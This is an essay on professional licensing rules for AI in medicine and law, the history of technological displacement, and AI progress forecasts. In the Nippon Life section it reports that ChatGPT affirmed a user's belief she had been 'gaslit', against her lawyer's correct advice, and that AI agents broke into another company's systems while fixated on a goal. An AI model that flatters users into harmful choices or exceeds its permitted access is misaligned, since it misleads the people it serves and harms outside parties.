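The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest body of American doctors, calls AI "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist doctors rather than replace them. In an AMA survey published in February 2025, 66% of physicians reported using AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier.

The AMA objected when Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor. In the pilot, which the state announced in January 2026, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding those for pain and attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system may renew without them. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, warned that AI without doctors' input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Renewal is easier than a first prescription because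 a doctor has already made the diagnosis, but a renewal visit is also when a doctor might notice that something has changed. Doctronic reported that its system agreed with physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but the company ran that test itself, and it didn't test renewals. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would go further and let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if both its state and the Food and Drug Administration approved.

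In August 2025, the governor of Illinois signed a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide psychotherapy. Therapists may use AI for paperwork such as scheduling and, if the client consents, for notes, but AI may not make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The state's association of social workers supported the law. Earlier that year, the American Psychological Association had asked the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, to look into chatbots that pose as therapists.

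The fear behind the law is well founded. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, because some of the characters presented themselves as psychiatrists (Ruttenberg, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, 2026). Ruttenberg wants every state to do the same. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

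But some chatbots do help. In March 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot it had built to treat mental illness. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average over four weeks, much more than among people on a waiting list. Clinicians monitored the conversations and could step in, and the trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist. Illinois law would stop a company from offering Therabot as therapy unless a licensed professional conducted it. People there can still tell their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot not advertised as therapy, so the law may restrict products built and tested for therapy the most.

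### When does a chatbot practise law?

American states allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice or represent others, under rules against the unauthorised practice of law. Anyone may represent themselves or publish general information, such as a book on how evictions work. But a person without a licence may not tell a particular tenant what to file.

These rules were once much looser. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that an 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 practise law, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave every voter that right. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court refused to accept a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, explaining that the licence protected clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In the late nineteenth century, companies began to do legal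 work such as drafting documents, and they were stronger competitors for lawyers than the occasional amateur. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917.

Earlier legal software also led to disputes over the rules. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in wills and contracts, but the state legislature changed the law within months to allow it.

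In the leading case on chatbots, the insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI in federal court in Illinois for interfering with a settlement, helping a claimant abuse the courts, and practising law without a licence. According to Nippon, Graciela Dela Torre settled her disability claim in January 2024 and signed away the right to reopen it. When her lawyer reminded her of this a year later, she gave the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it answered that she had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 court filings, including one with an invented citation. Nippon relies on the state's older statute, written for unlicensed individuals, although the 1917 ban on corporations practising law looks like the better fit.

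OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and that a program which predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other claims require. These positions are less contradictory than Kalish suggests, since a legal handbook is also helpful and has no intentions. Nippon's better answer is that the defendant is a company, not a chatbot. Nippon also cites OpenAI's report on AI agents that broke into another company's systems, which described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal. Under the licensing law, though, the court has to decide whether drafting motions for one person's dispute is practising law, and if so, whether OpenAI did it or Dela Torre did, as she was entitled to.

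Two recent studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, and the share has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain.

### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Language models can invent court decisions with plausible names and quotations, and courts have punished lawyers who cite them. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim whose papers cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research the client had done with AI. The judges warned that lawyers who file false citations risk proceedings for contempt of court. In July a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not an effective deterrent and removed three lawyers from a case. In September the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000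 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. By the end of 2025 Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected more than 500 court decisions about AI fabrications from around the world, many of them involving people who represented themselves.

Professional bodies have set conditions on AI use rather than banning it. According to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*, the Alabama State Bar's 2026 formal opinion encourages lawyers to use AI but cautions them to be open with clients about it so they don't inflate their bills. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour for a memo that used to take ten hours and now takes four, the honest bill falls from $3,000 to $1,200. California legislators also took up the matter. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, reports that the law firm Holland & Knight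 considers the state one of the first to do so.

Trials suggest that AI helps with legal work, though the best-known one tested students. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students six realistic assignments, such as drafting a memo or analysing a complaint. The students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with Vincent AI, which searches a legal database before it answers. Both tools made students much faster on most assignments, and o1-preview improved quality on more assignments than Vincent did. But work done with o1-preview contained more invented material, while work done with Vincent contained about as little as work done without AI. Searching a legal database therefore prevents much of the invention that has embarrassed lawyers in court, and newer models are a good deal stronger than either tool was.

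Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by doing research and first drafts, the tasks in that trial. Their jobs had not shrunk by the last count before the newest models were released. The National Association for Law Placement found that 93.4% of American law graduates of 2024 had work ten months after graduating, the highest share it had recorded. That figure covers hiring up to early 2025, so it is weak evidence about what firms will do with tools that now draft far better. A firm that bills clients for its juniors' hours also has a reason to adopt the tools slowly, because it loses income when the work takes less time.

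### Safety, income and someone to answer for errors

These rules are meant to protect clients, protect the profession's income, and make sure that someone answers for mistakes, and a single rule can serve all three purposes.

| Rule | Clients | Income | Answering for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare pays only if a physician makes the final reading | The physician may catch the software's mistakes | Radiologists keep the fee | A named physician is responsible |
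| Illinois bars AI from conducting therapy | Vulnerable people avoid untested chatbots, and also tested ones | Therapists face fewer cheap rivals | The state can discipline a licensed therapist |
| Only lawyers may give legal advice | Clients avoid incompetent advisers | Lawyers face fewer cheap rivals | Clients can sue or complain to the bar |
| Lawyers must check their citations | Clients and courts get real law | Little effect, and some extra work | The lawyer who signs pays the penalty |

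The last rule is the easiest to defend, because it burdens only the profession that applies it. The ban on unlicensed legal advice is the most open to suspicion, because lawyers gain customers from it whether or not it makes clients safer. Nippon's suit adds to the suspicion. The ban exists to protect people like Dela Torre, but the plaintiff is her opponent, which wants to recover its legal costs.

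A professional body's motives can be judged by what would change its mind. If it cares about safety, it should relax its rules when good trials support the new tool, as Swedish screening services did when they let one radiologist read most mammograms. If it wants someone to be answerable for mistakes, it should accept other ways of ensuring that, such as insurance. Doctronic has taken out malpractice cover for its AI, so that a patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal has someone to claim against. A body that rejects both the trials and the insurance is probably protecting its members' income.

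Holding a professional responsible is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, however. A radiologist who signs hundreds of software readings a day may be responsible for all of them without having looked closely at any. The lawyers who filed false citations were also all licensed and had signed their filings.

### People who cannot afford a professional

Supporters of the restrictions argue that people consult a lawyer or doctor because they can't judge the matter themselves, so they can't judge the adviser either, and by the time a mistake shows, the deadline has passed or the disease has spread. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. A chatbot can also repeat the same bad advice to thousands of people,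 more than a single quack could reach.

The case against them starts with how little help many people get now. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Upsolve, a charity, wanted to train volunteers who are not lawyers to advise New Yorkers sued over debts, and sued to stop the state treating this as unauthorised practice. It won a first ruling in 2022, but a federal appeals court set that aside in September 2025. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians for every 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in rich countries, and the Kenyan assistant cost four cents a patient. Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026) makes the libertarian argument that AI could do far more to help doctors "if we let them".

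Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the chatbot with. Lawyers tend to compare it with a lawyer, but a tenant who faces eviction alone would otherwise get no advice. Dela Torre's story is weak evidence about that tenant, because she had a lawyer who gave her the right answer, and she preferred the chatbot's. The Therabot trial made a comparison like the tenant's, between a chatbot and a waiting list, and the people using the chatbot did far better. Courts could run a similar trial by offering a well-tested legal chatbot to half of the tenants who arrive without a lawyer, and counting how many in each half keep their homes.

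## How far do the past cases apply to AI?

Some people expect AI to follow the course of earlier tools, and they have good historical arguments. Groups that felt threatened by a tool have rarely stopped it when most other people gained from it. Engineers usually fixed the faults that early critics found, and working life changed only as fast as organisations could adapt. Others reply that displaced workers could always move to tasks the machine could not do, but that AI may learn those tasks too.

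### The case for the comparison

Transformer sets out the case that resistance will fail because more people gain from a new tool than lose their work to it. Skilled textile workers lost their livelihoods in the 1810s, but nearly everyone else could buy cheaper cloth. Legal software may likewise put junior lawyers out of work, while most people would notice only lower fees.

The histories mostly support the claim that new tools are rarely stopped in the long run. Venice kept its presses, and New York's newspapers eventually computerized. But opponents have often delayed a tool long enough to make a difference to their own careers. New York's printers held off automation for nine years and then secured lifetime jobs. A 45-year-old lawyer needs to know about the next twenty years, and the long-run pattern doesn't tell her much about them. The failure of resistance also doesn't show that a tool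 is good. Radiologists welcomed the first mammogram software, but it did not help them find more cancers.

The argument about early faults also holds only in part. Engineers made ENIAC's tubes reliable, and surgeons learned to avoid most bile duct injuries. But nobody found a cheap way to keep expert systems up to date, and firms stopped promoting them. ENIAC's failures were immediately obvious, so its staff could fix them and see whether the fixes worked. AI has likewise improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. An invented court case is easy to detect with a legal database, but a poor judgement about whether to settle a lawsuit may never be discovered.

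*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the argument about organisations. The three AI researchers call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They reject the view that superintelligent AI will overcome every obstacle. They also reject the view that technology must adapt to professions and rules as they now stand, and give bans on AI legal advice as an example of resistance that blocks progress.

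Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years however quickly AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the obstacle but ask whether they could be faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that adoption in fields where mistakes are dangerous lags decades behind invention.

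The forty-year wait for electric motors to raise productivity supports the argument that organisations must change before they benefit from a new tool. So does the Kenyan clinic trial, in which staff often ignored sound warnings from their AI assistant. But some tools spread quickly because they needed little reorganisation. Keyhole surgery became the usual way to remove gallbladders within about five years, because patients asked for it and hospitals already had operating theatres. AI needed even less from mathematics departments, because anyone with a model and a proof checker can prove a theorem without a department's help. People without lawyers have also taken up chatbots faster than law firms have. The argument is therefore strongest where a hospital or firm has to change first, and weakest where customers or rivals can use the tool without waiting for it to change.

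A change that is slow across a country can be sudden for people in one workplace. AT&T took 61 years to replace its switchboards with dials, but as soon as a city changed over, the number of jobs there for young operators fell by at least half.

### Who gets the new tasks?

Klowden, a scholar of art, and Tao, a mathematician, argue against the comparison in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). They say that past technologies mostly affected secondary parts of intellectual work, such as communicating results. The printing press, for example, spread ideas, but people still had to think of them. They argue that AI can automate much of the creation itself, so for the first time a proof or a picture no longer shows that someone did the thinking once needed to produce it.

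This describes scientists better than it describes the people who worked for them. At Langley, calculating was a secondary part of an engineer's job but the whole job of the women in the computer pool. Electronic computers, spreadsheets and compilers had also been replacing mental work for decades before the recent AI tools. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) is therefore too simple when it contrasts AI, which replaces mental work, with earlier machines, which mainly replaced physical effort.

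Klowden and Tao make a stronger case that AI breaks the link between a piece of work and the thinking behind it. Teachers, employers and licensing boards judge people by their work because it has usually been good evidence of skill. The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved more problems, then did worse without it. A calculator could hide weak arithmetic in the same way, but it could not write an essay or plan a proof.

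The effect on jobs depends mostly on what happens after a machine takes over a task. Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, an essay from about 2018, points out that NASA's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber its human computers of the 1960s. Each increase in computing power made it possible to solve new problems, and people had to work out how to program the machines to solve them. Dorothy Vaughan moved from human computer to programmer when she learned FORTRAN. The argument depended on computers being unable to write their own programs, but AI can now write many of them.

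For example, suppose a law office spends 100 hours a week drafting contracts. Software takes over the drafting, but people have to check the drafts, which takes 30 hours. If lower prices bring in four times as many contracts, checking takes 120 hours, and the office needs more staff than before. Now suppose the software also learns to do nine-tenths of the checking. People then have only 12 hours of work on those contracts, and the office would need more than 33 times as many contracts as it started with to fill the original 100 hours.

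Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, described the extreme version of this a decade later. He expected people to become less important to production, as horses had become less important to farming after the tractor arrived. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1918 and about 3 million by 1960. Lower horse prices could not have prevented the decline, because a farmer would not have wanted even a free horse once a tractor did the same work for less than the cost of keeping the horse.

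An earlier machine, the railway, had increased demand for horses in the nineteenth century. Trains replaced stagecoaches on long routes, but towns needed more horses to haul goods to and from the stations. Britain's hand-loom weavers also had a boom before they were ruined. Job growth after a new tool arrives is therefore weak evidence that the tool will always create jobs.

Leontief's comparison with horses is weaker in other respects. Horses supplied only strength, and they could not retrain, own shares or vote. Leontief himself wanted governments to share out work and income more widely. Some customers also prefer to deal with a person, and courts and patients want someone who can be held responsible for mistakes. These advantages would keep some people in work, and political decisions could determine who receives the income from the machines, but neither guarantees anyone a job in their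 old profession.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is the "time horizon", which METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore fails half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may not spend two hours on them itself.

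In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If that continued, horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years. That is roughly the length of a master's degree, so someone who retrained for a task that AI could not yet do might find that it could by the time they graduated. By contrast, Langley's human computers had about two decades between the laboratory's first computer and the end of hand calculation.

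*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

The tasks also had answers that a computer or a strict marking scheme could check. In the same update, METR tested models on tasks that depend on judgement. It asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task.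 They asked AI agents to do open-ended research and write it up, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

Results inside AI companies are just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involved in running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with a benchmark trend, which implied that the best models in September 2026 would succeed 80% of the time on 26.7-hour tasks. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

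Naam's 12 minutes and Udinmwen's 46% can both be right. Real work includes tasks with missing files, unclear instructions or no solution, and these fail whether they are short or long. If 15% of all tasks fail for such reasons, a model can reach 80% only on tasks where it makes almost no mistakes of its own. Naam's gap therefore partly reflects problems in the work itself as well as the limits of the models. But a business that wants to replace a worker still has to deal with those problems, just as the worker does.

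AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

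Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably be able to replace a company's whole research staff during 2027. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that, while agents were taking on harder work, people still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to release a system.

### Doctors and lawyers are not weavers

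When the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808, most weavers could not vote. Transformer's essay points out that AI now threatens people such as lawyers, doctors, writers and accountants, who make up a much larger share of the population than skilled textile workers did and have far more influence over politics and the media. Few of these professionals objected when self-checkout machines threatened supermarket cashiers. They also have professional bodies, and licensing rules already give doctors and lawyers control over some tasks.

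This could make resistance stronger than in any of the earlier cases. But Comin and Hobijn expected lobbying to delay a new technology only when it was not vastly better than the old one. Medical associations might delay AI for decades if it becomes only somewhat better than doctors at treating patients, but governments and insurers would find the delay hard to defend if it becomes several times better.

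Licensing rules also control some tasks better than others. A state can refuse to let software sign a prescription, but it can hardly stop patients from asking a chatbot what is wrong with them. The professions are divided too. Most American physicians use AI, and a doctor who opposes it in the clinic may still be happy to use it to draft a will. Printers and musicians were easier to organise because most worked for a few large employers and the members of each group feared the same machine.

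### Is AI still underrated?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckoned that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

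| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
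| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| National output and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had a stake in the result, but he also scored his own forecasts. He reported that the forecasts that missed had predicted much slower progress than occurred. The widest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reported that AI seemed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November AI helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

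People who followed AI closely often made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some enthusiasts expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the measurable parts had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%.

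So AI's critics can't assume that current forecasts are exaggerated. In the last row of the table, however, the forecasters who expected little were right. A benchmark measures how well a model does a task, but the effect on a profession also depends on its members' other tasks, how much more customers buy, who may legally do the work and who pays for it. Geoffrey Hinton was largely right about software reading scans but wrong about radiologists' jobs. MYCIN did as well as the specialists, but no hospital used it for routine care.

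Forecasts can also be wrong in either direction. People in the 1960s predicted fewer clerical jobs than there turned out to be, while forecasts from around 2010 predicted too many bank teller jobs. The lack of a visible effect of AI on employment in 2026 therefore doesn't show that the effect will stay small. Electric motors brought modest gains in 1900 and larger ones in the 1920s.

Forecasters have done worse outside technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write the rapid-progress scenario. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, agents and large revenues, but he expected far more AI propaganda than appeared and an internet split between ideological camps. We can't predict what a medical board or a parliament will do by extending a trend in test scores.

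### What would tell the two views apart

If AI is like earlier tools, people should keep doing most of the new tasks it creates. Otherwise, software should take over those tasks soon after they appear.

| What to watch | If AI resembles earlier tools | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, such as supervising AI agents | People still do most of them ten years later | Software takes over most of them within a few years |
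| Workers who retrain after losing a job to AI | Most keep the new job | Many lose that one to AI as well |
| Professions whose services get cheaper and sell more | Some hire more people | Nearly all cut staff even as sales grow |
| New firms that organise their work around AI from the start | They need different staff | They need hardly any staff |

The last row would also test Kapoor and colleagues' view. A new firm has no old habits or departments to change, much as a new factory in the 1920s had no overhead shafts. If organisations are the main obstacle, new firms should pull far ahead of old ones. If new firms do no better, the models are probably not good enough yet.

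Writing instructions for AI models was a new task a few years ago, and Klowden and Tao note that software can now largely automate it. Designing useful tests for AI models is also fairly new work, but METR's staff still do it better than the models.

National job totals would answer the question slowly and could mislead, as they did with bank tellers. Counts by occupation can also hide a change in who holds the jobs, as the census figures for telephone operators did. A better method would be to ask the same workers every year which of their tasks are new, then record who or what does each of those tasks one year and five years later.
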